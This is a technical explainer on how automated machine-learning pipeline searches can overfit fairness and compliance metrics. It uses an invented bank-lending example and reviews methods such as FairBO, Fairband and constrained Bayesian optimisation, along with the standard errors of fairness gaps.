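# Does automated pipeline search overfit to fairness and compliance metrics?

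## What pipeline search does and what overfitting to a fairness check means

Automated machine learning (AutoML) software builds a prediction model from a dataset and a metric supplied by the user, such as the share of correct predictions. It tries many pipelines and returns the one that scores best. A pipeline is the whole chain of steps from raw data to prediction. Researchers have since added fairness measures to the metrics, so the search looks for a model that is accurate and also treats groups such as men and women alike by some numerical standard. Weerts, Pfisterer and colleagues reviewed this work in *Can Fairness be Automated?* (2023) and warned that treating fairness solely as an optimisation problem can have adverse side effects. One worry is that the search returns a model that scores well on the fairness measure but does not treat people fairly.

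Suppose a bank wants a model to decide loan applications. The numbers in this example are invented. The bank has records of 5,000 past borrowers, showing their income and debts, whether they repaid, and which of two groups, A or B, they belong to. It has to choose how to fill in missing incomes, which type of model to use, and how to set it up. One full set of these choices is a configuration. Settings fixed before training, such as the depth of a decision tree, are hyperparameters, and searching over them is hyperparameter optimisation. Neural architecture search searches over the structure of a neural network, such as how many layers it has and how they connect, and often over its training settings too.

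Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, showed that software could make all these choices in a single search by treating the choice of learning algorithm as one more hyperparameter. Their tool covered 39 classification methods. The number of candidates grows quickly. Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn, in *Overfitting in Combined Algorithm Selection and Hyperparameter Optimization*, used a search space with two encoders for categories, three ways to fill in missing values, four feature selectors, eight scalers, three ways to reduce dimensions and 17 classifiers, which gives 9,792 combinations before counting hyperparameter settings.

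No search tries everything, so it needs a rule for what to try next. The simplest is random search, which draws configurations blindly. Auto-WEKA used Bayesian optimisation, which runs as a loop:

1. A statistical model, fitted to the results so far, proposes the configuration with the largest expected improvement over a reference score, such as the best found so far.
2. The software trains that configuration and measures its error.
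3. It adds the result to the record and refits the statistical model.
4. When the time budget runs out, it returns the configuration with the lowest measured error.

### Training, validation and test data

The bank cannot measure error on the records a model learned from, because a flexible model can partly memorise them. So it splits the file. Each configuration learns from 3,000 training records. The search then scores it on 1,000 other records, the validation set, and compares configurations by that score. The last 1,000 records form the test set, which stays out of the search until the bank has chosen its model. In symbols, the search picks

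c* = the configuration c that minimises L(c; D_train, D_valid),

where L is the error on the validation data D_valid after training on D_train. Many systems use cross-validation instead of one fixed split: the training and validation records swap roles over several rounds and the software averages the scores.

The winner's validation score is a biased estimate of its performance on new applicants, because the bank picked the winner for its good score. The test score doesn't have this bias as long as it plays no part in the choice. If the bank dislikes the test result, picks another configuration and tests again, it is using the test set as a second validation set.

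### Fairness as a number

Suppose one configuration gives these results on the validation set.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 800 | 200 |
| Repaid | 600 | 120 |
| Repaid, and the model approves | 480 | 84 |
| Defaulted | 200 | 80 |
| Defaulted, and the model approves | 40 | 12 |
| All approvals | 520 | 96 |

The model is right about 792 of the 1,000 people, an accuracy of 79.2%. Write Ŷ = 1 for an approval, Y = 1 for a borrower who repaid, and G for the group. The demographic parity gap compares approval rates:

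| P(Ŷ = 1 given G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 given G = B) |

Here that is 520/800 − 96/200 = 0.65 − 0.48 = 0.17. The equal opportunity gap makes the same comparison among people who repaid, so it is a difference in true positive rates:

| P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, G = A) − P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = 1, G = B) |

Here it is 480/600 − 84/120 = 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10. Equalised odds is stricter. It requires equal approval rates among those who repaid and also among those who defaulted:

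P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 given Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and y = 1

The second comparison is between false positive rates, 40/200 = 0.20 against 12/80 = 0.15, a gap of 0.05. A search needs a single number, and *FairBalance* (2021) describes a common choice, the average odds difference. This is the mean of the two differences, which is 0.075 here. Signed differences can cancel, so an average of zero does not by itself establish equalised odds.

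In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalised odds and equal opportunity because they thought demographic parity was seriously flawed. Demographic parity lets a lender accept qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the acceptance rates match. It also rules out a perfect model when repayment rates differ between groups. In the bank's data, 75% of group A and 60% of group B repaid, so a model that approved everyone who repaid and no one else would have a demographic parity gap of 0.15 and an equal opportunity gap of zero.

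All these definitions concern probabilities in a population, but the bank has only counts. Hardt and colleagues set sampling error aside, arguing that with reasonably balanced groups and outcomes the relevant quantities "can be estimated to very high accuracy". That simplification is sensible in a paper about definitions but much less safe in a search, where group B may have only 120 repaying borrowers and hundreds of configurations are compared on them.

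### Putting the check into the search

A compliance threshold turns one of these numbers into a pass or a fail. Under the four-fifths rule in US hiring guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The bank's configuration would fail, at 0.48/0.65 = 0.74, but eight more approvals in group B would bring it to exactly 0.80. Under the guidelines, even a ratio below 80% may not count as adverse impact if the difference rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A search that only requires a "ratio of at least 0.8" omits that qualification. Weerts and colleagues object to using the rule as a fairness metric at all, because it belongs to a narrow part of US labour law and turning it into a metric takes several steps of abstraction that probably invalidate the measurement.

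Suppose the bank instead requires an equal opportunity gap of at most 0.05, and the search has scored five configurations on the validation set.

| Configuration | Accuracy | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.0% | 0.14 |
| 2 (the one above) | 79.2% | 0.10 |
| 3 | 78.5% | 0.04 |
| 4 | 77.0% | 0.07 |
| 5 | 75.0% | 0.01 |

When the limit is a constraint, the search discards every configuration that breaks it and picks the most accurate of the rest. Only configurations 3 and 5 meet the limit on the validation set, and the search picks 3 because it is more accurate. Constrained Bayesian optimisation also predicts how likely a configuration is to meet the limit before training it. When the gap is a second objective, there is no limit, and the search returns the Pareto front, which contains every configuration that cannot be improved on one metric without loss on the other. Here, the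 front contains configurations 1, 2, 3 and 5. Configuration 4 is excluded because 3 is more accurate and has a smaller gap.

A constraint is easier to use because it yields a single answer, but Weerts and colleagues see more value in the Pareto front. A constraint changes the goal to finding the best model that is still allowed, someone has to set the limit in advance, and changing the limit may mean running the whole search again. The choice of method matters a good deal for how people use the output, but it doesn't affect how reliable the scores are. Both methods compare validation estimates, and Weerts and colleagues note that a configuration that meets the constraint or lies on the front in validation may not do so on the test set.

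### What it means for a search to exploit a metric

People often say that an optimiser "exploits" or "games" a metric, and the words suggest a motive. A pipeline search has none. The only thing that passes from a trained model back into the loop is its score, so two configurations with the same accuracy and the same gap are interchangeable, whatever produced the numbers. Suppose one has a small gap because it reads group B's finances better, another because of which 120 people happened to land in the validation set, and a third because it approves nearly everyone. To exploit a metric, for a search, is to select candidates that score well for reasons other than the property the user wanted. Random search can do it too, since keeping the best score is all it takes. (Bayesian optimisation has its own technical sense of "exploitation", which is trying settings close to ones that have already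 done well. That is ordinary good practice.)

### Three ways for a pass to mislead

"Overfitting to a fairness metric" can refer to quite different failures, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

In the simplest case, the score does not hold for new people. Configuration 3 had a gap of 0.04 in validation, but its true gap among all future applicants might be 0.09. Schröder and colleagues describe how this happens with accuracy. When many configurations are tried, some do well on the validation set by chance, and a search that keeps the best score tends to favour them. The same reasoning should apply to a fairness gap, though their experiments did not measure one.

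Meta-overfitting is the difference between the chosen configuration's validation score and its true score, so it is 0.05 for the gap just mentioned. Overtuning means that the search ends with a configuration whose true performance is worse than that of one it had earlier ranked best. Suppose the leading configuration after 50 trials has a validation accuracy of 78.0% and a true accuracy of 77.5%, and a new leader after 200 trials has 78.5% and 77.0%. The last 150 trials raised validation accuracy by half a percentage point and lowered true accuracy by the same amount. As *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2024) points out, this happens one level above ordinary overfitting, because the choice of settings has overfitted the validation data, whether or not the model's parameters have overfitted the training data.

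In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) formally defined overtuning and meta-overfitting and showed that meta-overfitting can occur without overtuning, but not the reverse. For example, if chance improves every configuration's validation score by the same two points, the ranking doesn't change and the search still picks the right one. They argue that meta-overfitting is therefore not the central concern, because a search uses validation error mainly to rank configurations and its absolute value doesn't matter. They also reanalysed published search results on predictive performance and found that in roughly 10% of cases overtuning left the user with a configuration worse than the default or the first one tried.

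I would not carry that last argument over to compliance thresholds.

A limit of 0.05 applies to the size of the gap. If the bank underestimates every configuration's gap by 0.05, it still ranks the configurations perfectly by gap, but it deploys a model that breaks its own rule.

Adaptive overfitting is the part of meta-overfitting that arises because later candidates depend on earlier scores from the same data. Random search has none, because each draw is independent of earlier results, so any meta-overfitting it shows comes from selecting the best-scoring configuration. Bayesian optimisation favours regions that scored well, including those that did so by luck. Schröder and colleagues separate the two effects by taking all the configurations proposed at a given step, not only the best-scoring ones, and averaging their meta-overfitting over many repeated searches. If that average rises during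 the search, the proposals are increasingly fitted to quirks of the validation set.

In a different kind of failure, the score holds on new people but the metric doesn't serve its purpose. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the documentation of an open-source fairness toolkit, treats fairness as something nobody can observe directly and demographic parity as one model for measuring it. A model can therefore meet a fairness metric without being fair. Hardt and colleagues note that a model which gives everyone the same answer trivially satisfies equalised odds. If the bank's model approves all 1,000 applicants, every gap is exactly zero, and accuracy is 72% because 720 of them repaid. Under the 0.05 constraint, the search would choose configuration 3 over this model. If the gap is a second objective instead, the model joins the Pareto front, since only another configuration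 with a gap of exactly zero could displace it. A person looking at the front would probably spot it. Weerts and colleagues expect such extreme solutions to be rare on the front and worry more about subtle versions that are hard to detect. For example, a lender might close a gap in false positive rates by making more mistakes about the better-off group, which in most cases doesn't help the other group.

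The remaining failure is choosing a metric because it gives a pass. Configuration 2 has a demographic parity gap of 0.17, an equal opportunity gap of 0.10 and an average odds difference of 0.075. If the bank's policy requires only that "the fairness gap" stay below 0.08, an analyst can compute all three, report the average odds difference and pass without changing the model or the data. Somebody has to choose a metric, because many fairness criteria cannot hold at the same time, and Weerts and colleagues stress that each rests on its own empirical and normative assumptions. An analyst can defend the average odds difference on those grounds before seeing any results, but choosing it because the other two failed is searching over metrics for a pass. A fresh sample of applicants may well reproduce the 0.075, so testing on new data will not expose the problem, though a record of which metrics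 the bank computed and when it chose one could.

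## How a search uses a fairness constraint or objective

*Fair Bayesian Optimization* (Perrone, Donini and colleagues, 2021) presents FairBO, a search with a hard limit on a fairness gap. It is designed to work with any type of model, because it changes only the hyperparameters and treats the rest of the pipeline as a black box. The method starts from the observation that models of similar accuracy can differ a lot in fairness. On a dataset about reoffending, switching from one random forest to another with different hyperparameters lowered accuracy from 69% to 67% and cut the unfairness score from 0.13 to 0.04.

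### FairBO step by step

1. The software draws a few configurations at random, trains them, and records the validation error and the validation gap of each.
2. It fits two Gaussian processes, one to the errors and one to the gaps. A Gaussian process is a statistical model which assumes that similar settings give similar results. For any untried configuration it supplies a predicted value and a standard deviation.
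3. It picks the configuration x with the highest value of EI(x) × P(c(x) ≤ ε), where EI is the expected improvement in error, c is the gap and ε is the limit.
4. It trains that configuration, records the two results and refits both Gaussian processes. Then it goes back to step 3.
5. When the budget runs out, it returns the configuration with the lowest measured error among those whose measured gap is within the limit.

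The expected improvement has a closed form:

EI(x) = σ(x) · [z Φ(z) + φ(z)], with z = (f* − μ(x)) / σ(x)

Here μ(x) and σ(x) are the predicted error and its standard deviation, f* is the lowest error so far among configurations that passed the fairness check, and Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of the standard normal distribution. The value is high when the predicted error is low or very uncertain.

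Suppose the limit on the gap is 0.05 and the bank's best passing configuration so far is configuration 3, with an error of 21.5%. The search is comparing two hypothetical candidates.

| | Candidate X | Candidate Y |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error, with standard deviation | 20.0% ± 1.5 | 21.0% ± 1.0 |
| Expected improvement, in points | 1.62 | 0.70 |
| Predicted gap, with standard deviation | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.04 ± 0.02 |
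| Probability that the gap is at most 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Product | 0.11 | 0.48 |

X promises more than twice the improvement, but the search tries Y, because X will probably break the limit.

If no configuration has passed yet, there is no f* to improve on, so FairBO ignores error and looks only for the configuration most likely to pass. It can also use a pass/fail result instead of a measured gap. With several limits, it either combines them into one pass/fail result or multiplies the separate probabilities of passing, which treats the limits as independent.

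The search uses the probability only to decide what to try next. In step 5, a measured gap of 0.049 passes and one of 0.051 fails, no matter how few people the measurement is based on.

### What FairBO's experiments measured

Perrone and colleagues used three standard datasets: Adult (whether a person in the US census earns over $50,000), German Credit (whether a borrower is a good or bad risk) and COMPAS (whether a defendant will reoffend). The groups were men and women in the first two, and white people and everyone else in COMPAS. In the main comparison, they tuned random forests and limited the demographic parity gap to at most 0.05. Each search began with five random configurations. They split the data at random into 70% training and 30% validation, ran ten repetitions, and reported the validation error of the best configuration that met this limit.

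FairBO found accurate models that met the fairness limit faster than random search or ordinary Bayesian optimisation. On the Adult dataset, it needed about a fifth as many evaluations as random search to reach the same solution. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation had no information about the limit and sometimes kept refining accurate models that broke it. In one run shown in the paper, ordinary Bayesian optimisation never found a model that met the limit, and the one random search found was only as accurate as always predicting the majority class.

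Perrone and colleagues also compared FairBO, which only adjusts settings, with methods that build fairness into training. With a linear model and a looser limit of 0.1, FairBO's validation error on Adult was 17.5%. A specialised method called FERM reached 16.4%, and rebalancing the data before training gave 17.8%. The three methods ranked in the same order on the other two datasets.

They then tested which settings affected the gap, using 1,000 random configurations for each pairing of algorithm and dataset. The most influential settings tended to control regularisation, which is how strongly training limits a model's complexity. For random forests, it was the maximum tree depth. They conjecture that a more regularised model relies less on group membership and anything correlated with it, though at the extreme it ignores all its inputs and trivially satisfies every fairness definition.

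This design compares search methods fairly because each has the same budget and starting configurations. It measures how quickly each method reaches a low error among models that meet the fairness constraint on the validation data.

The main experiments can't show that the returned model stays within the limit for new people, because they have no test set. The same 30% of the records is used to guide the search, determine which models pass and calculate the reported error. Ten repetitions reduce the uncertainty about the average validation result but don't remove the selection bias. This also makes the comparison between methods harder to interpret. A method that finds passing models sooner might partly be finding models that pass by chance, and validation error can't distinguish the two.

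This could matter on a dataset as small as German Credit, which has 1,000 records and leaves 300 for validation. If a model approves 70% of applicants and the two groups have 150 people each, the standard error of the demographic parity gap is about 0.053, slightly more than the 0.05 limit. Unequal groups would make it larger. So a measured gap under 0.05 on that dataset is weak evidence about the true gap, even before any selection among configurations. These experiments don't establish whether FairBO's winning configurations truly met the limit, though they may well have.

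### Giving up the hard limit

The simplest alternative to a limit is to add accuracy and fairness together. Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bandit-Based Algorithm for Fairness-Aware Hyperparameter Optimization*, did this in a search called Fairband, which ranks configurations by

o = α · a + (1 − α) · f

where a is an accuracy metric, f is a fairness metric, both run from 0 to 1 with higher being better, and α is the weight on accuracy.

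Fairband builds on Hyperband, a method that saves computation by training most configurations on only a little data. Unlike Bayesian optimisation, Fairband doesn't model the scores. In its most exploratory round, it draws 81 random configurations and trains each on about 1.2% of the training set. It keeps the best third by the combined score, triples the data, and repeats until one configuration has trained on the full set. Four other rounds start with fewer configurations and more data for each. Together, the five rounds cover 143 configurations.

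This assumes that a model's balance of accuracy and fairness on a small sample predicts its balance on the full dataset, which is not obviously true. Using a dataset of half a million bank account applications, Cruz and colleagues found that models became more accurate but less fair as their training data grew. The early rounds can still rank configurations correctly if all of them shift in the same way, but the early fairness scores clearly overstate how fair the models will be when trained on the full dataset.

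Somebody has to choose α, and Fairband can do it automatically:

α = 0.5 · (f̄ − ā) + 0.5

where f̄ and ā are the average fairness and accuracy of the models trained so far. If the models are on average fairer than they are accurate, the weight on accuracy goes up, and if they are more accurate than fair it goes down. The formula is the straight line that maps the full range of possible differences, −1 to 1, onto the full range of weights, 0 to 1.

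For the five configurations in the bank's earlier table, with f defined as one minus the equal opportunity gap, average accuracy is 0.781 and average fairness is 0.928. This makes α about 0.57, and the search picks configuration 3, as it did under the hard limit of 0.05. With α fixed at 0.9, it would pick configuration 1, which has a gap of 0.14. The automatic weight also depends on how the bank expresses the disparity. Using a ratio between the groups would change the average fairness, and therefore the weight, even though the models would be the same.

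Cruz and colleagues object to a hard constraint because it targets a single trade-off, which may not be attainable, and leaves users unaware of the other options and how much accuracy each would sacrifice. A weighted sum also avoids an abrupt change at the limit. If the limit is 0.05 and chance moves a measured gap from 0.051 to 0.049, a constrained search accepts a model it would have rejected, while the weighted sum changes by at most 0.002. However, a weighted sum doesn't cap the gap, since enough extra accuracy can always offset more unfairness. A bank that must stay under 0.05 would still have to apply the limit afterwards.

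A Pareto search doesn't fix one weight. ParEGO, a common method, uses Bayesian optimisation on a weighted combination of the objectives and changes the weights during the search to explore different parts of the Pareto front.

Perrone and colleagues argue for using a constraint when a law or regulation already sets the metric and the acceptable range. They ran ParEGO and a second multi-objective method on the Adult dataset with the same number of evaluations as FairBO. The multi-objective methods found a better Pareto front overall, but FairBO found better models in the region with a gap of at most 0.05 because it focused its evaluations there. This comparison also used validation scores.

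The choice between a fairness constraint and a fairness objective depends mostly on whether the limit is already settled. A bank with a fixed limit of 0.05 gains little from detailed results on models with gaps of 0.15. A bank that is still setting its policy needs to see that moving from configuration 1 to configuration 3 lowers accuracy by 2.5 points and reduces the gap from 0.14 to 0.04, and a constrained search may never show this tradeoff.

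As with a constraint, a model that is on the front in validation may not be on it in testing. Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues (2022) measured this effect in *Mind the Gap*. They also pointed out that models can stay on the front but change order, so a user who picked a model from the "accurate" end may get a different trade-off. They tuned random forests on German Credit by random search, with precision and recall as the two objectives. They scored each front by its hypervolume, the area of the plot that its models cover, where larger is better. On the test data, they calculated an optimistic hypervolume from the returned models that were still undominated there and a pessimistic one from those that fared worst.

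| Random forest, number of configurations tried | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Validation hypervolume | 0.643 | 0.656 |
| Optimistic test hypervolume | 0.627 | 0.638 |
| Pessimistic test hypervolume | 0.606 | 0.572 |

The extra 300 configurations improved the validation front but also made it riskier to pick from, since the unlucky choices on it got worse. The experiment measured precision and recall on one small dataset, not a fairness gap. The argument applies equally to a fairness gap, though, because the validation and test sets each have their own sampling error whatever the metric.

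### When the constraint is noisy

Bayesian optimisation researchers had dealt with uncertain constraints well before anyone used them for fairness. Gelbart, Snoek and Adams (2014), in *Bayesian Optimization with Unknown Constraints*, give the example of a company that wants a cookie with as few calories as possible, provided that at least 95% of people like it. Each recipe goes to a panel of tasters, and the panel only gives an estimate of the share who like it. However large the panel, the company can't be certain that a recipe meets the requirement. So they restate the problem: minimise the expected calories, subject to

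P(the constraint holds) ≥ 1 − δ

where δ is the risk of a violation that the user will accept. The company now has to choose two numbers, the 95% in the requirement and the confidence that the recipe meets it. For the bank, the first is the 0.05 limit on the gap. FairBO has no equivalent of the second in its final choice.

Gelbart and colleagues multiply expected improvement by the probability of meeting the constraint, as FairBO later did. They measure improvement against the best *expected* result among configurations that meet the constraint with the required confidence, whereas FairBO measures it against the best configuration observed to meet the constraint. They also model panel results as counts, so that 19 out of 20 is weaker evidence than 1,900 out of 2,000. A fairness gap is a difference between two such proportions, so a search could model it in the same way by using the counts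 for each group.

A search that picks the best configuration measured as passing will keep some whose true gap is just over the limit but measured just under it, and discard some with the opposite error. If reducing the gap lowers accuracy, the configurations slightly over the limit also tend to be more accurate than those comfortably inside it, so the search may well select one of them. Hernández-Lobato, Gelbart and colleagues (2015) note in *A General Framework for Constrained Bayesian Optimization using Information-based Search* that "the best feasible observation might be infeasible in practice".

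Letham, Karrer and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments*, describe two ways to choose the winning configuration using the fitted model's posterior rather than the raw measurements. The posterior is the model's estimate of each configuration's true value, given all the results.

- Take the configuration with the lowest predicted error among those that meet every constraint with probability at least 1 − δ.
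- Take the configuration that maximises (B − predicted error) × P(all constraints hold), where B is a baseline error, such as the worst error among acceptable configurations.

In the bank's case, configuration 3 has a measured gap of 0.04. If several configurations with nearly the same settings had gaps of 0.06 or 0.07, the Gaussian process would attribute part of the difference to chance and estimate configuration 3's true gap at 0.055, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The probability that it meets the limit would then be only 0.40. Configuration 5 has a measured gap of 0.01 and an estimated true gap of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.015, so its probability is 0.98. The bank would choose configuration 3 by raw score, but if it required 95% confidence it would choose configuration 5, which is 3.5 points less accurate but much more likely to meet the limit.

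With a baseline error of 28%, the second rule also picks configuration 5, which scores 2.9 against 2.6 for configuration 3. But if configuration 3's probability of meeting the limit were 0.50 instead of 0.40, it would score 3.25 and the rule would pick it, despite an even chance of a breach. That risk may be reasonable when tuning a web server, but the rule with an explicit confidence level seems a better fit for a compliance limit.

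Noise also affects the search itself, because f* is uncertain when nobody knows which configurations really pass. Letham and colleagues handle this by averaging. Their method draws many plausible sets of true values for the configurations already tried, works out the best passing configuration and the expected improvement within each set, and takes the mean. They compared it on four artificial problems with a simpler version that plugged in the model's best guess. Each run had 50 noisy evaluations, and they repeated it 100 times. The averaging method found better solutions that truly met the constraints. Without noise the two methods are identical, so the advantage must come from the treatment of noise. The simpler version tended to cluster its trials around settings with good objective values and doubtful feasibility. (The averaging method has its own critics: *Human-Algorithm Collaborative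 Bayesian Optimization for Engineering Systems* (2024) mentions a judgement that it explores too much, because it gives no value to settings already tried.)

Requiring very high confidence can also make a search perform worse. One program in that comparison counted a configuration as its current best only if each constraint had at least a 99% probability of being met. In many rounds no configuration qualified, so the program ignored the objective and searched only for feasibility, and it did worse than the version with a looser rule.

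In an experiment by Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, a nominal confidence of 95% that a model met a constraint was evidently much too high for one search method. They tuned a neural network for recognising handwritten digits, with a limit of two milliseconds on prediction time, and compared their own search rule with constrained expected improvement, the rule that FairBO uses. Both methods used the posterior with δ = 0.05 to make their final choice. The researchers then measured the final choices again, ten times for each of five runs, and counted any violation of the time limit as an error of 100%. The average error was 7% for their method and 49% for constrained expected improvement. If the compliant measurements had errors near 7%, roughly 45% of the repeat measurements for constrained expected improvement broke the limit, perhaps because the statistical model fitted the timings badly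 or because some runs had found nothing that qualified.

That experiment compares two ways of searching. Both used the posterior at the end, so it doesn't measure what the posterior adds over the raw score. The constraint was also on running time, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about fairness gaps.

The fairness case is also harder than Letham and colleagues' applications at Facebook because of how configurations are measured. At Facebook, each configuration got its own experiment with a known standard error, and measuring again brought new information. In a pipeline search, every configuration is evaluated on the same validation records. Feurer and colleagues point out that this differs from ordinary noisy optimisation, since evaluating a model repeatedly on the same data cannot recover its true value. If the 120 repaying borrowers from group B in the validation set happen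 to be unusually easy to recognise, the measured gap will be too small for configuration 3, its neighbours, and most of the others. The Gaussian process will then fit a smooth, consistent pattern with high confidence. Choosing by the posterior can correct for luck peculiar to one configuration, but not for an error they all share.

### Systems from 2026

Recent systems have widened the search from hyperparameters to whole pipelines. The two described here use the older ways of combining the scores.

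*HAMLET4Fairness* (Giovanelli, Pisano and Calegari, 2026) is a Pareto search that lets data scientists and domain experts write rules about which pipelines are allowed. For example, a rule can require a bias-mitigation step to come before feature engineering. The software removes pipelines that break the rules and runs ParEGO on the rest, with balanced accuracy and a fairness ratio as the two objectives. After each round, it proposes new rules based on patterns among the good and bad pipelines, and a person can accept or refuse them. The rules constrain a pipeline's structure but don't limit the fairness ratio of the pipeline that is finally chosen.

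The evaluation uses cross-validation, which is more careful than a single split, and keeps the mix of outcomes and sensitive groups the same in every fold. It also measures fairness across combinations of gender and race. This can expose discrimination that neither attribute shows by itself, but it makes the groups smaller and the ratios noisier. In tests on German Credit, Adult and COMPAS, each method had an hour, and at least one version of HAMLET4Fairness matched or beat a search without rules, as measured by the hypervolume of the front during optimisation. Giovanelli and colleagues describe no test set outside the cross-validation in their main text. For these experiments, they also used fixed thresholds to accept new rules automatically. A few lucky scores in the first 15 minutes could therefore produce a rule that excludes competing pipelines for the rest of the hour.

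Simões and Correia (2026), in *Exploring the impact of fairness-aware criteria in AutoML*, use a genetic algorithm that scores each pipeline by a weighted sum, with a weight of 0.8 on performance and 0.2 on fairness. The algorithm keeps a population of 25 pipelines, favours the higher-scoring ones, and creates new candidates by combining and altering them. Each pipeline includes a choice of training records and columns, so the search can change the data as well as the model. Fairness is the average of three gaps, each between the best- and worst-placed combinations of sensitive attributes. Performance includes the true positive rate, so that a pipeline can't do well by rejecting everyone.

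Their design keeps test data separate from the search. They divided each of three datasets into five folds, ran the search on four, and tested the winning pipeline on the fifth. The search made its own validation split within the four folds. Repeating this for each test fold with 30 random seeds produced 150 winning pipelines per dataset. Compared with a search for performance alone, average fairness improved by 14.5% and average performance fell by 9.4%.

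The averages conceal large differences between datasets. On a dataset of credit card customers, the equalised odds gap fell from 0.91 to 0.68, but on Adult it fell only from 0.99 to 0.97, both close to the worst possible value. Some combinations of age, race and sex in Adult are so rare that a handful of people can decide a subgroup's error rate, which probably explains much of the gap there. Simões and Correia report the winners' test scores but not their validation scores, so their tables show that the fairness term helped on unseen records, but not how much the validation scores overstated the winners' performance.

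## Why choosing the smallest measured gap misleads

A validation gap can differ from the true gap because of which applicants the bank happened to draw. The standard error measures the typical size of this difference, which depends mostly on how many people are in the smaller group.

### The standard error of a gap

Suppose a model approves a share p of a group. One person's decision is 1 or 0, with variance p(1 − p), so the average over n independently drawn people has variance p(1 − p)/n. The two groups contain different people, so their errors are independent and the variances add, even though the gap subtracts one rate from the other:

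SE = √[ p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B ]

For example, a validation set might have 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, with a model that approves about 30% of each group. Group A contributes 0.21/900 = 0.00023 to the variance of the measured approval gap, and group B contributes 0.21/100 = 0.00210. The total is 0.00233, so the standard error is 0.048. About 90% of the variance comes from group B, even though it has only 10% of the people. Doubling group A to 1,800 people would only lower the standard error to 0.047, while doubling group B to 200 would lower it to 0.036.

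For the equal opportunity gap, n counts only the people who repaid. The bank's earlier table had 600 such people in group A and 120 in group B, so configuration 2's measured gap of 0.10 has a standard error of 0.045. That is compatible with true gaps from about 0.01 to 0.19.

Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues proved in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) that the estimated demographic parity gap approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows, so we can use the standard error to calculate a probability. They use this approximation only when each group has at least 30 approvals and 30 refusals, a requirement the example just meets.

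Now suppose the model's true gap is 0.10 and the limit is 0.05. It passes if the measured gap falls between −0.05 and 0.05:

P(pass) = Φ((0.05 − 0.10)/0.048) − Φ((−0.05 − 0.10)/0.048) ≈ 0.15

(Strictly, a model with a gap of 0.10 can't approve 30% of both groups. Rates of 35% and 25% give a standard error of 0.046 and a 14% chance of passing.)

### Twenty candidates instead of one

A bank might tolerate a 15% chance of wrongly passing one model. But if a search tries 20 such models with independent errors, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.85²⁰ = 0.96. The smallest of the 20 measured gaps will typically be about 0.02, even though every true gap is 0.10.

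Real candidates aren't independent. The search scores them on the same people, and most of them make the same decision about most people. Suppose two models each approve a share p of a group but disagree about a share q of it. Then both approve the same p − q/2, the covariance of their decisions is p(1 − p) − q/2, and the correlation between their sampling errors is

ρ = 1 − q / (2p(1 − p))

With p = 0.3, two unrelated models would disagree on 42% of people, and ρ would be zero. The table shows how the 0.96 changes as the models become more alike, assuming every pair disagrees equally often and every true gap is 0.10.

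| Share of people two models disagree about | Correlation of errors | Chance that at least one of 20 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | 0 | 0.96 |
| 20% | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 5% | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| 0% | 1 | 0.15 |

Cooper, Lee and colleagues, in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often retrained models agree. They trained 101 random forests on resampled versions of the same training data and estimated how likely two forests were to give the same answer for each person in the test set. On COMPAS, about half the people had an agreement rate below 0.7, and nearly a quarter had a rate close to 0.5, the same as for two coin flips. These figures imply that two forests disagreed on roughly 20% or more of people on average. On Adult, most people had an agreement rate above 0.9. The forests differed in their training samples but not their hyperparameters, so they are only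 a rough guide to a search, but they suggest that the middle rows of the table are realistic.

Correlation doesn't change the average number of wrong passes, which is three out of 20 in every row. It makes them come together, so it isn't much comfort that several configurations passed. (When later candidates depend on earlier scores, the calculation needs different bounds, which come with the discussion of repeated use of one validation set.)

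### A 300-person split of German Credit

The earlier standard error of 0.053 for German Credit assumed two groups of 150 people. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) gives the usual counts as 690 men and 310 women, so the 30% validation split that Perrone and colleagues used has about 207 men and 93 women. With the same approval rate of 70%, the standard error is

√(0.21/207 + 0.21/93) = 0.057

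That is a little further above the 0.05 limit. The problem is worse when age is the sensitive attribute, because only 190 people in the dataset are 25 or under. The table compares these splits with three hypothetical ones in which the model approves about 30% of each group.

| Validation people in each group | Standard error | Chance that a model with no gap passes | Chance that a model with a gap of 0.10 passes |
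|---|---|---|---|
| 500 and 500 | 0.029 | 92% | 4% |
| 900 and 100 | 0.048 | 70% | 15% |
| German Credit by sex, 207 and 93 | 0.057 | 62% | 19% |
| German Credit by age, 243 and 57 | 0.067 | 54% | 22% |
| 975 and 25 | 0.093 | 41% | 24% |

A useful check would have a high number in the third column and a low one in the fourth. On German Credit, with the gap measured by sex, a perfectly fair model fails 38% of the time, and a model with twice the permitted gap passes almost 20% of the time. These rates are for a single model, before the search selects one.

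The dataset's sex labels are also wrong, which a larger sample would not fix. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, one code covers both single men and women who are not single, so users cannot recover a person's sex from it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) traces the mistake to the original documentation, which led users to believe that they could. A measured "gap between men and women" on German Credit therefore compares two groups defined by a mix of sex and marital status.

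### The largest difference among many groups

Picking the lowest score makes disparity look smaller than it is. Measuring disparity as the largest difference among several groups has the opposite effect.

Even with two groups, sampling error can inflate the average measured gap if the metric ignores the gap's sign. If a model has no true gap and a standard error of 0.048, its measured gap will be positive or negative by chance, with an average size of 0.039. With more groups, the metric is usually the highest group rate minus the lowest. Each group's rate has its own error, so the metric tends to compare the groups with the most and least favourable errors.

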